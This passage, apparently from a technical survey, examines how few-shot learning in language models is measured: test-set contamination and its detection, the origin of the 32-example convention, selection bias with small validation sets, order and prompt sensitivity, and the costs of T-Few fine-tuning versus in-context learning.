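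This is weaker evidence against few-shot learning than it seems. About 30 of the 51 pairs involve models without instruction tuning, some of which did not even give a permitted answer. Fairseq MoE scored 0.0% on a news-sentiment dataset with three possible labels, where random guessing would get about a third right. The significance test was also strict. On StrategyQA, which had 229 test questions, a model needed to beat the baseline by about 8 points to reach the 99% significance level. Davinci-001 beat it by 5.2 points with a few examples, and this counted as a failure.

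Newer datasets may also be harder. Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models, then checked how well a fine-tuned model did on the rest. Its accuracy was unrelated to the datasets' release year (R² = 0.001). This is a useful control, but fine-tuning teaches a model the dataset's labelling conventions, which a zero-shot model has to infer from the prompt. One of the 2023 datasets, FOMC, involves classifying statements about monetary policy as "hawkish" or "dovish", which is probably harder to do without examples than judging whether a film review is positive. Newer datasets could therefore be harder for a zero-shot model without being harder for a fine-tuned one.

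Model strength is another confound. The four models with the oldest training data account for half of the 56 pairs with newer datasets, but only about a quarter of the other pairs. Li and Flanigan's comparison within each model controls for this better, and it also found better performance on the older datasets.

A late release date doesn't guarantee that a task was unseen either. The FOMC dataset was released after the GPT-3 models' training data was collected, but some of these models could generate examples from it. Its creators had tested GPT-3 models on the dataset before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then used those inputs for training.

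These models date from 2020 to early 2023, and they failed almost completely on new datasets. Today's leading models do far better than guessing on newly written problems, including competition mathematics published after their training data was collected. They can't have memorised the answers to these problems, but they may have trained on similar ones, since new competition papers resemble old ones. Invented languages, like those of Gummadi and Terzi, come closer to an unseen task.

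### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 models from 2021 to mid-2024, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began reporting that they put instructions and benchmark-like questions into pretraining. The two main tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

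Newer models might score higher because they used more computation, so the researchers fitted this formula to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches a threshold, c_e, and then rises with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

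They then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The lead nearly disappeared on both tests.

Changing the question format helped show what the newer models had gained. ARC (science questions) and HellaSwag (story endings) normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks one.

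| Test | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, cloze | 0.1 | not tested |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | not tested |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps below 2 points is statistically significant. The newer models had a large advantage only when the same questions were presented as multiple choice. If they had memorised the answers, at least some of that advantage should also appear in the cloze format. Practice with multiple choice therefore explains the advantage better than memorisation does.

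The researchers also tested the remedy on a gap they had created. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, which gave the copies a lead of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K over the originals. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals then reduced the gap to 0.6 points on each test.

However, the remedy works only if every model gets enough practice that more would make no difference. Otherwise, models with a head start keep some of their advantage. The remedy also needs plenty of task data. In the preprint, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that such data may be expensive or may not exist, and that training on a developer's private data could be hard to correct for. The tester must also be able to fine-tune each model, which rules out many commercial ones.

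Equal practice also doesn't correct for memorised test answers. A model that has memorised a fifth of the items keeps that advantage however many other questions all the models practise on. After training on 100,000 multiple-choice questions, every model has seen the format, so the test fairly compares how well they do after training but can't show how well any of them would have coped with an unfamiliar task.

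### How exposure changes the final score and the gain

Exposure generally raises a model's final score, but it can make the adaptation gain look smaller. Suppose that exposure adds e₀ points to the zero-shot score and e₃₂ points to the score after 32 examples. Then

$$\text{observed gain} = \text{gain without exposure} + (e_{32} - e_0)$$

The gain shrinks when exposure raises the zero-shot score more than the 32-shot score. This is likely when the model has already trained on labelled examples of the task, because the 32 examples then repeat much of what it has learned.

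If a model has memorised a random share m of the test items and always gets those right, a score of s becomes m + (1 − m)s. The gain is multiplied by 1 − m, since the memorised items have no room to improve. The table applies this to an invented model whose score would rise from 55% to 75% without memorisation.

| Earlier exposure | Zero-shot | After 32 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
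| A fifth of the test items, always recalled | 64% | 80% | 16 |
| Many labelled examples of the task | 72% | 80% | 8 |
| A fifth of the test items, recalled only when the prompt shows the dataset's layout | 55% | 80% | 25 |

All three exposed models end up at 80%, so the final score overstates their ability by the same 5 points. The gain is too small in two cases and too large in the last, where the examples in the prompt bring back memorised answers that the zero-shot prompt did not. Using gains instead of final scores to remove the effects of earlier training may therefore just replace one bias with another.

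Li and Flanigan's tests on RTE show the more common pattern. Adding a few examples raised davinci-001's score from 57.4% to 65.0%, a gain of 7.6 points, but raised the later davinci-003's score from 83.8% to 85.6%, a gain of only 1.8 points. Exposure to the task during training would produce this pattern, but so would better instruction tuning. Li and Flanigan doubt that instruction tuning explains it, because from davinci-001 to davinci-002 zero-shot scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on newer ones. However, few-shot scores rose on five of the seven newer datasets over the same step, so davinci-002 had not simply become worse at new tasks.

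A large gain can also be misleading. The original davinci gained 20.9 points on RTE, far more than either successor, but it only rose from 29.6% to 50.5%, which is about chance. The examples probably taught it little more than to answer in the right form.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved newer models, which had more practice, less than older ones. At equal computation, the gain was 7.1 points smaller on MMLU and 16.8 points smaller on GSM8K. Judged by gain alone, the newer models would look like worse learners, but they had probably just learned more before the test.

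### Looking for exposure in secret training data

Outsiders can't check most models' training data, and Zhang, Klyman and colleagues found in *Position* (2025) that most developers publish no figures on its overlap with test sets. Developers who do check may cover only the data they added themselves. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search for exact matches, near matches and similar meaning between 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items. This checks the added tasks carefully, but it can't rule out that the model saw test items in pretraining.

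One way to detect exposure from outside uses the shrinking gain itself. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure how probable a model finds each passage in a dataset, then put another passage from the same dataset in front of it and measure again. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra passage usually helps by showing the style and subject. If the model has trained on the dataset, the passage adds little and may disrupt what it has memorised. The contamination score is the share of the N passages that become less probable:

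$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0]$$

Here Δ(xᵢ) is the change in the average log-probability of passage xᵢ, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when that change is negative. On models with public training data, the method separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Zawalski and colleagues then tested more than 40 recent models on common benchmarks. Most scored well below the range that suggests direct training on the benchmark, though a few were close to it or stood out from other models.

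Training on closely related data also raises a dataset's score, so a high score does not prove that the dataset itself was in the training data. Some unseen datasets score as high as 60%. This sensitivity is partly useful in a transfer evaluation, because related data can also make a task less new.

The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that needs only the model's output. It checks at up to 16 places in each document whether extra context changes the model's guess at the next token. On 11 open models it reached an average AUC of 0.95, but the unseen datasets were all newer than the training data, so differences in style or subject may have helped.

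The contamination test did not work on the leading commercial and open-weight models that Lau and colleagues tried. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, which made their results unreliable. For two DeepSeek models and Kimi-k2.6, datasets that had probably been in training scored close to ones from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the new datasets on any of the five models. Lau and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' ability, because context can change few predictions when a model already gets nearly every token right. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a strong model never trained on the benchmark.

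Later training stages also make exposure harder to detect. Reasoning models learn from worked solutions as well as answers, and *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that a tester usually has only the questions and answers, not the solutions used in training. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that no method it tested could reliably tell which part of a benchmark a model had trained on. For RTE, that part could be the training set or the test answers, so a detector that correctly reports exposure may still not show whether the score reflects a learned skill or memory.

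Even if we knew for certain that a model had been exposed to a task, we would not know how much that changed its score. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect by exposing models to the answers himself. He built 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one from the task. He trained one LoRA adapter on the answers to half the tasks and another on the answers to the rest, then compared the two on every task. Adapters scored about 25% on tasks whose answers they had not seen, which is the score expected from guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language, and the effect persisted when he reworded the tasks. On the same database tasks, Gemma 4 gained more than three times as much as Mistral 7B, so no standard correction can be subtracted from an exposed model's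 score.

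## Why 32 examples, and how much they can settle

The choice of 32 examples per task on SuperGLUE comes from GPT-3's prompt limit, which Brown and colleagues give as 2,048 tokens. Dividing that limit evenly between 32 examples and one new question leaves about 62 tokens for each, or roughly 43 English words. A short sentence pair from RTE fits in that space, but a question about a long passage does not.

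Nothing in the results distinguished 32 from other numbers of examples. GPT-3's average score rose steadily as the researchers added examples, and it needed fewer than eight per task to outscore the fine-tuned BERT-Large. The researchers used different numbers on other tests, such as 70 for StoryCloze and 100 for the word puzzles.

### How one model's limit became a convention

In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) wanted to show that a small model could match GPT-3 with the same amount of labelled data, which meant 32 examples per task. They couldn't reuse GPT-3's examples, because for most tasks it had received a different 32 for each test item, and they asked for the rest without success. Instead, they drew 32 from each of the eight SuperGLUE training sets with a fixed random seed and published them as a benchmark called FewGLUE.

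Pattern-exploiting training (PET) rewrites each example as a text with a gap and fine-tunes a model to fill it. For entailment, the word in the gap is "yes" or "no". With ALBERT, a model of 223 million parameters, PET averaged 74.1 on SuperGLUE's development data, against 73.2 for GPT-3, which is 785 times larger. If ALBERT had been trained on thousands of labelled examples, the comparison would not have shown that a small model can learn from a few.

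CrossFit uses 16 examples per class for classification tasks and 32 examples for other tasks, and Ye and colleagues cite earlier work, including Schick and Schütze's, for these sizes. For a two-class task such as RTE, both rules give 32. By this time the number no longer depended on prompt length, because fine-tuning processes examples a few at a time, and ALBERT and BART could have trained on any number of them. Researchers used 32 to compare methods on equal data.

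Longer prompts have since removed the original reason. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, put thousands of examples into a prompt, nearly as many as in some full training sets, and scores were still rising on many datasets with a large number of labels. They also found that fine-tuning needed more data than in-context learning but could overtake it with enough. A ranking of methods at 32 examples may therefore reverse at 3,000.

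Testing with a small, fixed number of examples is still useful because it allows comparison with older results and resembles the position of someone who has time to label only a few dozen items. Neither reason favours 32 over 25 or 50, and 32 is an awkward choice for tasks with many classes. If a task has 14 equally common classes, the chance that 32 random examples include none from a given class is (13/14)³², or about 9%, so on average more than one class is missing. CrossFit's rule of 16 examples per class avoids this, but it would give such a task 224 training examples, seven times as many as RTE.

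### What the label "32-shot" can leave out

A score described as 32-shot may depend on far more than 32 examples. FewGLUE also contains up to 20,000 unlabelled examples per task, which Schick and Schütze made by removing the labels from the original training sets. In PET, several fine-tuned models label these examples, and a final classifier trains on them. A variant called iPET repeats the labelling over several rounds, using a larger set each time, and it raised the average to 76.8.

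Unlabelled text is usually cheaper than labels, but someone with a new task may not have 20,000 suitable items. Schick and Schütze tested how much these items mattered by leaving out PET's final stage. On three tasks, the group of fine-tuned models averaged 68.0 without unlabelled examples, while the final classifier averaged 66.6 with them. PET therefore didn't need the unlabelled data to reach its score on these tasks, although iPET does need it. In PET, the data served mainly to produce one small model instead of many.

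Labelled examples can go uncounted too. Each CrossFit task has a development set as large as its training set, and Ye and colleagues used it to tune the settings for fine-tuning. A model adapted to RTE therefore draws on 64 labels. They disclose this, but "16 per class" counts only half of the labels. For tasks that had a separate test set, Brown and colleagues also used development sets to choose the number of examples.

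Even a zero-shot score can depend on labelled data. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, point out that the developers of CLIP, OpenAI's image classifier, tuned its prompts on the 1.28 million training images from the same benchmark they used to report its zero-shot accuracy. Tuning the prompts alone raised accuracy by 5%.

It is not always clear what counts as one example. In MultiRC, a SuperGLUE task, each question comes with a passage and a list of possible answers. Several answers may be right, and the model judges each one separately. If each question has five possible answers, 32 questions provide 160 yes-or-no labels. Schick and Schütze calculate that FewGLUE's 32 MultiRC examples would take up more than 10,000 tokens, about five times what GPT-3 could read at once. Brown and colleagues report using 32 examples for this task, as for the others,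 so they presumably counted them differently or chose much shorter ones.

### What 32 validation examples can detect

In most published 32-shot tests, the 32 examples serve for adaptation and the final score comes from a much larger set of test items. But someone who really has only 32 labels must also use them to make decisions, such as which prompt to use or when to stop training (Mosbach and colleagues faced this second choice when they fine-tuned OPT). Suppose a setting gets 24 out of 32 validation examples right, or 75%. The standard error is

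$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{32}} \approx 0.077$$

or 7.7 points. The usual 95% interval runs from about 60% to 90%.

Now suppose that a second setting is truly better, with an accuracy of 80% against 75% for the first. If the tester tries each on its own 32 examples, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 10 points, twice the difference itself. The better setting comes out ahead only about two times in three. For a 5-point difference to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, each setting needs

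$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.80 \times 0.20)}{0.05^2} \approx 534$$

examples. Even then the tester would miss the difference half the time, and to detect it four times out of five would take about 1,090.

Testing both settings on the same examples reduces the number needed, because items that are easy or hard for both no longer add noise. If only the better setting is right on 10% of items and only the worse setting is right on 5%, the number falls from 534 to about 230, which is still about seven times 32.

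Large differences are easier to see. If a prompt doesn't get the model to do the intended task, and the model scores 50% instead of 80%, the gap will usually show on 32 examples. That many examples are enough to reject a bad setting but not to choose among several reasonable ones.

The more settings a tester tries, the more misleading the best score becomes. Suppose 16 settings all have a true accuracy of 75% and the tester tries each on a separate set of 32 examples. The best will score about 88% on average, purely by luck. If all 16 share the same examples, their scores rise and fall together, so the overestimate is smaller but doesn't disappear.

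The same bias affects current prompt tuning. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt's score on the items used to pick it was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than a reference score for the whole shortlist, depending on the subject and the tuning method.

Only part of this excess is luck. The reference gives every prompt on the shortlist nearly equal weight (one that is 10 points more accurate gets only about 11% more weight), so a truly better prompt would also exceed it. A better comparison is with another of their baselines, which repeatedly chooses the best prompt on one part of the items and scores it on the rest. Against that baseline, reusing the items inflated the score by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is small but enough to change which of two closely matched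 models scores higher.

### Examples, order, wording and seed

Two testers can give the same model 32 examples of the same task and still report different scores. They may have drawn different examples, put them in a different order or worded the prompt differently. If they fine-tuned the model, they may also have used different random seeds, which determine the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training examples.

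In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured separately how the choice of examples and their order affect in-context learning. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples, put each set into ten different orders, and scored all 100 combinations on 500 test items. Across 15 models, the standard deviation was 2.3 points when they changed the examples but kept the order rule fixed, and 2.0 points when they reordered the same examples. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten orders differ by about 6 points.

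Larger models' scores generally varied less, but those of GPT-5 nano, the most recent model tested, varied by 2.3 points with the order of the examples and 2.0 with the choice of examples. These figures include some noise from the limited number of test items, but they are much smaller than the swings of tens of points that earlier researchers found when they reordered the examples in GPT-3's prompt.

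In *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, however, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) argued that many earlier studies had attributed effects to the order of the examples that came from the choice of examples. To separate the two, they varied one factor ten times while holding everything else fixed, took the standard deviation of the results, and repeated this with 20 different settings of the other factors. The table gives the average standard deviations for two models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, in points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

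| What varied | Flan-T5 | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 2.24 | 1.04 |
| Which examples had labels | 2.13 | 0.86 |
| How the data was split into training and test sets | 2.17 | 0.66 |
| Which labelled examples went into the prompt | 2.12 | 0.74 |
| The order of the examples | 0.87 | 0.46 |

With everything else held at a single fixed choice, as in some earlier research, order seemed to account for 3.01 points in Flan-T5, more than all the factors together. That estimate depended on which examples were fixed.

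The number of classes helps to reconcile the two studies. Pecher and colleagues found that order generally mattered more when there were more classes. The film reviews have two classes, while Li and colleagues' classification tasks have between four and fourteen. Order therefore probably matters less on a task like RTE than on one with many classes.

Adding examples reduces some of this variation. Pecher and colleagues found that the choice of examples mattered less as the prompt grew, though the effect of order didn't change consistently. Bertsch and colleagues, who used far longer prompts, found that shuffling the examples mattered less than in short ones. Worked solutions may be an exception. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested five random orders of the same examples and found that the spread in results stayed low on classification tasks but grew with the number of examples on reasoning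 tasks. However, the two kinds of task seem to have been tested on different models, so the task may not be the only cause.

The wording of the prompt can have a larger effect than the examples or their order. Schick and Schütze trained ALBERT on the same 32 examples with their own prompts and with GPT-3's. On MultiRC, the model got 37.9% of questions completely right with their prompts and 25.4% with GPT-3's. On RTE, it did slightly better with GPT-3's, scoring 71.8% against 69.8%. Neither set was better in general, so a tester couldn't have known in advance which to use. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) reports that prompt format, the choice of examples and the order of answer options change in-context results by 30% on average and by up to 70%. Those figures describe extremes in older models, so they aren't comparable with the standard deviations above.

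Fine-tuning results also depend on which examples are used. Schick and Schütze drew two more sets of 32 and trained PET on each. Accuracy on RTE was 66.4% with the original FewGLUE set and 61.4% with each of the new ones. PET's average over three tasks was 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6 with the three sets, so it beat GPT-3's average of 65.4 on the same tasks with only two of them.

Brown and colleagues drew new examples for nearly every test item, which hides this kind of variation. The resulting score is roughly an average over many prompts, so it is a steadier measure of the model, but it doesn't show how much worse a user might do with one unlucky set of examples.

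Pecher and colleagues measure the effect of the training seed relative to other sources of variation. They take the variation due to one factor, subtract the variation due to all the others, and divide by the total. A positive score means the factor matters more than all the others combined. For BERT on the film reviews, the starting weights scored 0.33 and the order of training examples 0.45. On a topic-classification task with 14 classes, the scores fell to −0.50 and −0.55. These models were trained on up to 1,000 labelled examples, and the seed may well matter more with 32.

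### Choosing settings with nothing but the examples

Perez and colleagues studied what they call true few-shot learning, in which a tester has only the few examples and must make every decision with them. In the more common practice, which they call tuned few-shot learning, a model adapts to a few examples, but its developers choose the prompt and training settings using a large labelled validation set. They argue that this isn't really few-shot learning, because the developers could have used the validation examples for training instead.

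They tried two standard ways to choose settings without extra labels. Cross-validation divides the examples into K groups, or folds. It adapts the model on all folds but one, measures the loss on the one left out, and repeats this for each fold. The second method, minimum description length, goes through the folds in sequence and measures the loss on each after adapting only on the earlier ones:

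$$\text{CV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\text{all folds except } k \rightarrow k), \qquad \text{MDL} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(1,\dots,k-1 \rightarrow k)$$

Here L(a → b) is the loss on b after adapting on a. The tester picks the setting with the lowest value. Settings that predict well after very few examples have a shorter description length. The principle is that a good learner can compress the labels.

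In their first experiment, nine models completed factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was", with five examples in each prompt. The statements covered 41 kinds of fact, with an average of 12 candidate prompts for each. Both methods chose prompts that closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between a random prompt and the best one, and scored 5 to 7 points below the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% for a random guess.

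Choosing a prompt by cross-validation is also riskier than the average suggests. For most of the models, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only 56% of the time. In about 27% of cases, the choice lowered accuracy by around 13%. Raising the number of examples from 5 to as many as 40 brought no clear improvement, and neither did using more computation. Favouring prompts whose results varied less didn't help either.

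The second experiment is closer to a 32-shot fine-tuning test. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, fine-tunes ALBERT on FewGLUE's examples. Its developers had used validation labels to choose when to stop training and what fraction of the words to mask. Perez and colleagues chose among the same 16 combinations of these two settings using only the 32 training examples. They did this with FewGLUE's training set and three others of the same size, and scored the results on SuperGLUE's validation data.

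| How the settings were chosen | RTE | Average over eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 16, by validation labels | 63.2 | 69.4 |
| At random (mean of all 16) | 70.8 | 73.9 |
| Cross-validation on the 32 examples | 68.7 | 73.0 |
| Description length on the 32 examples | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| Best of 16, by validation labels | 76.7 | 77.2 |

Using the 32 examples to choose the settings worked no better on average than choosing them at random. Perez and colleagues found that performance across the eight tasks was 2 to 10% lower than with settings chosen using validation labels. Results also varied widely between example sets. On RTE, accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.0 points over the four sets with settings chosen by cross-validation, compared with 1.8 points with the best settings.

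Sampling error explains much of this. Cross-validation on 32 examples yields only 32 predictions for each setting. It compares losses instead of counts of correct answers, which helps somewhat, but the gap between the best and worst of the 16 settings averaged less than 8 points.

Honest selection probably lowers scores a little less than these figures suggest. Perez and colleagues picked the best settings and scored them on the same validation data, so the scores in the last row of the table are partly due to luck, as with the winning prompts in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The same applies to the best prompts in the first experiment, where Perez and colleagues estimated accuracy from 120 test items for each kind of fact. This doesn't affect the comparison with random choice, which neither method clearly beat for ADAPET.

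Perez and colleagues also note that when selection is honest, ADAPET's average falls from the published 77.3 to 73.0 or 73.4, below those of PET and iPET. iPET's 76.8 is clearly higher. PET's 74.1 is only about one point higher, and ADAPET's average varied by 2 to 3 points between example sets, so it is unclear which of those two is better. In any case, PET's settings came from its developers' earlier work, and Perez and colleagues doubt that anyone designed such elaborate methods without looking at validation results.

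In a preliminary test with ADAPET, cross-validation needed more than 2,000 to 3,000 labelled examples to choose better-than-average settings on two tasks. On a third, it did no better than average even with 9,000. Perez and colleagues suspect that the final retraining is part of the cause, since fine-tuning the same model twice can give quite different results.

Choosing the order of examples in a prompt requires fewer labels. Li and colleagues compared up to 128 orders on development sets of different sizes and found that the results levelled off at about 250 examples. The method needs no retraining, and averaging each order's score over ten example sets made the scores more reliable. Still, 250 labelled examples is a lot to use for ordering between 8 and 28. The search would also have to be repeated for each task, because the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better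 than a random order on another.

### Remedies and their limits

A tester can fix every setting in advance instead of choosing settings on the 32 examples. Liu and colleagues used one recipe for T0 on every held-out task and applied it unchanged to RAFT, a few-shot benchmark that withholds its test labels. Fixing the recipe prevents the tester from picking settings that happen to score well on the new task by chance. But the recipe's developers must have chosen it somewhere, usually with labels from other tasks, and Perez and colleagues object to comparing such methods directly with ones that had only the few examples. If the developers chose the recipe on the same benchmark, the validation labels they used still influence the result. A recipe that works well on most tasks may also work badly on a particular new one, and 32 examples will reveal this only if the failure is large.

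Repeating the test with several sets of examples deals with a different problem, the luck of the draw. Ye and colleagues used five sets for each CrossFit task, and Liu and colleagues reported the median of five. If a tester uses k sets, each in a new order, and n test items, the error of the average score is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{examples}} + \sigma^2_{\text{order}}}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

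Assuming Li and colleagues' figures of 2.3 and 2.0 points, an accuracy of 75% and 500 test items, the error is about 3.6 points with one set of examples and 2.4 with five. Adding more sets cannot reduce it below 1.9, because the test items stay the same. If every run uses the same prompt, the uncertainty due to its wording also remains.

A median is less sensitive than a mean to one very bad run, which is useful for comparing methods. But someone who labels 32 examples once and relies on the result could get that bad run. If one method scores 50, 78, 80, 81 and 82% and another scores 79, 80, 80, 81 and 81%, their medians are the same, even though the first method failed badly in one of its five runs. Testers should therefore report the individual scores or the range along with the median. Even five runs are too few to estimate how often a rare failure occurs.

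Hidden test labels prevent developers from tuning directly on the test answers. Perez and colleagues suggest that benchmarks release a few labelled examples and keep large test sets private. They also recommend that researchers submit a model ideally only once, report the number of submissions, list every prompt and setting they tried, and count all validation examples in the number of shots. By that rule, a CrossFit result on RTE would be 64-shot.

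Researchers can still tune against private test labels by submitting repeatedly, and private labels are no protection if the task's original training set is public, as it is for SuperGLUE. They can also be impractical for large models. Brown and colleagues found GPT-3 too big for most test servers, so they usually reported development scores when the test labels were private.

If a tester has a separate pool of labelled items, Zhang and colleagues' method offers a partial solution. It repeatedly splits the pool in two, uses one part to weight the shortlisted prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results. The confidence intervals then include the uncertainty from choosing among the prompts. However, they take the shortlist as given, so they don't show how the result would change if the tester ran the whole search again. The method also needs far more labels than a true few-shot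 setting provides. Splitting 32 examples in half would leave 16 for scoring, with a standard error of nearly 11 percentage points at 75% accuracy.

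## In-context learning against parameter-efficient fine-tuning on held-out tasks

Suppose a company wants one language model to do a thousand small tasks and has a few dozen labelled examples of each. In-context learning (ICL) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) both let it store one copy of the model instead of a thousand. For each task, the company also stores a short text of examples if it uses ICL, or a small file of trained parameters if it uses PEFT.

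In-context learning (ICL) adds computation to every prediction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) needs a training run for each task, but each prediction then takes about as much computation as a zero-shot one. If PEFT were also more accurate, ICL's main advantage would be convenience. Liu and colleagues argued in 2022 that PEFT was more accurate, based on a recipe they called T-Few.

### How T-Few works

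T-Few adapts the 11-billion-parameter T0 with (IA)³, which multiplies the network's internal signals by learned vectors. T0 is a transformer, a network whose layers combine attention and feed-forward steps. The attention step lets each token draw information from other tokens, and the feed-forward step then processes each token separately.

In attention, every token has a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The model compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys to decide how much weight each should get, then adds up their values in those proportions. (IA)³ rescales the keys and the values:

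$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(l_k \odot K^T)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)(l_v \odot V)$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. Training changes only the vectors l_k and l_v, along with a third vector that rescales the middle of the feed-forward step:

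$$(l_{ff} \odot \gamma(W_1 x))\,W_2$$

Here W₁ and W₂ are the layer's existing weights and γ is a fixed nonlinear function. Every entry of the three vectors starts at 1, so training begins from an unchanged T0. An entry above 1 strengthens a feature the layer already computes, and an entry near 0 suppresses it.

Each task's vectors contain about a million numbers, roughly 0.01% of T0's parameter count, and fit in a 4.2-megabyte file. Ten thousand such files would take up about as much space as T0. Because the vectors act on the signals and leave the weight matrices unchanged, the model can also process questions from different tasks in one batch, multiplying the signals for each question by the vectors for its task. ICL also allows mixed batches, but they are more awkward with methods such as LoRA, which change the matrices.

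T-Few also adds two terms to the ordinary loss, both designed around the way the test ranks the permitted answers by probability. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong ones only indirectly. The unlikelihood loss lowers them directly:

$$L_{UL} = -\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T^{(n)}} \log\left(1 - p(\hat{y}^{(n)}_t \mid x,\, \hat{y}^{(n)}_{<t})\right)}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} T^{(n)}}$$

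There are N wrong answers, and the n-th has T⁽ⁿ⁾ tokens. The loss is close to zero when the model gives every token of every wrong answer a low probability.

The second term deals with length. Suppose a two-token answer has a probability of 0.5 for each token, and a five-token answer has 0.7 for each. The whole short answer has a probability of 0.25 and the long one only 0.17, so the short one ranks first although the model is less sure of each word in it. Liu and colleagues therefore rank answers by their average log-probability per token, β, and train the model on the same quantity:

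$$\beta(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}), \qquad L_{LN} = -\log\frac{e^{\beta(x,y)}}{e^{\beta(x,y)} + \sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\beta(x,\hat{y}^{(n)})}}$$

In the example, the long answer now ranks first. If it is also correct, the loss is −log(0.7/1.2), or about 0.54. T-Few adds the three losses, so there are no weights to tune.

The recipe first trains the (IA)³ vectors for 100,000 steps on T0's upstream mixture, then on 20 to 70 labelled examples of each held-out task, the same numbers that Brown and colleagues used for GPT-3. The median is 41, so most of these results are not 32-shot.

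### What each prediction costs

Liu and colleagues counted floating-point operations, which are individual additions and multiplications. By a standard approximation, a model like GPT-3 with N parameters needs about 2N operations to read a token and 6N to train on one. T0 needs half as many as a GPT-3-style model of the same size, because each token passes through only half of its network.

A typical question, together with its permitted answers, takes 103 tokens, and a labelled example takes 98. The cost of one prediction is therefore

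$$\text{T-Few: } 11\times10^{9} \times 103 \approx 1.1\times10^{12}$$

$$\text{GPT-3 with 41 examples: } 2 \times 175\times10^{9} \times (41\times 98 + 103) \approx 1.4\times10^{15}$$

GPT-3 with in-context learning (ICL) uses nearly 1,300 times as much compute at inference as T-Few, a parameter-efficient fine-tuning method. ICL accounts for a factor of 40, because it makes the prompt 40 times longer. The remaining factor of 32 comes from GPT-3's much larger size and different architecture.

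Training T-Few on one task takes 1,000 steps of eight sequences:

$$3 \times 11\times10^{9} \times 1{,}000 \times 8 \times 103 \approx 2.7\times10^{16}$$

GPT-3 uses that much computation in about 19 predictions. The training run took half an hour on a single graphics processor and cost about two dollars at 2022 prices.

The break-even point of 19 predictions depends heavily on what T-Few replaces. The same arithmetic gives very different answers for other users of ICL:

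| ICL with 41 examples, on | Operations per prediction | Predictions needed to repay T-Few's training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, reading the examples every time | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 19 |
| GPT-3, with the processed examples stored | 3.6 × 10¹³ | about 780 |
| The 11-billion-parameter T5, reading the examples every time | 4.5 × 10¹³ | about 615 |

If both methods ran on the same model and in-context learning stored its processed examples, fine-tuning would save almost no computation per prediction. However, storing 32 processed examples of 512 tokens each for GPT-3 would take more than 144 gigabytes.

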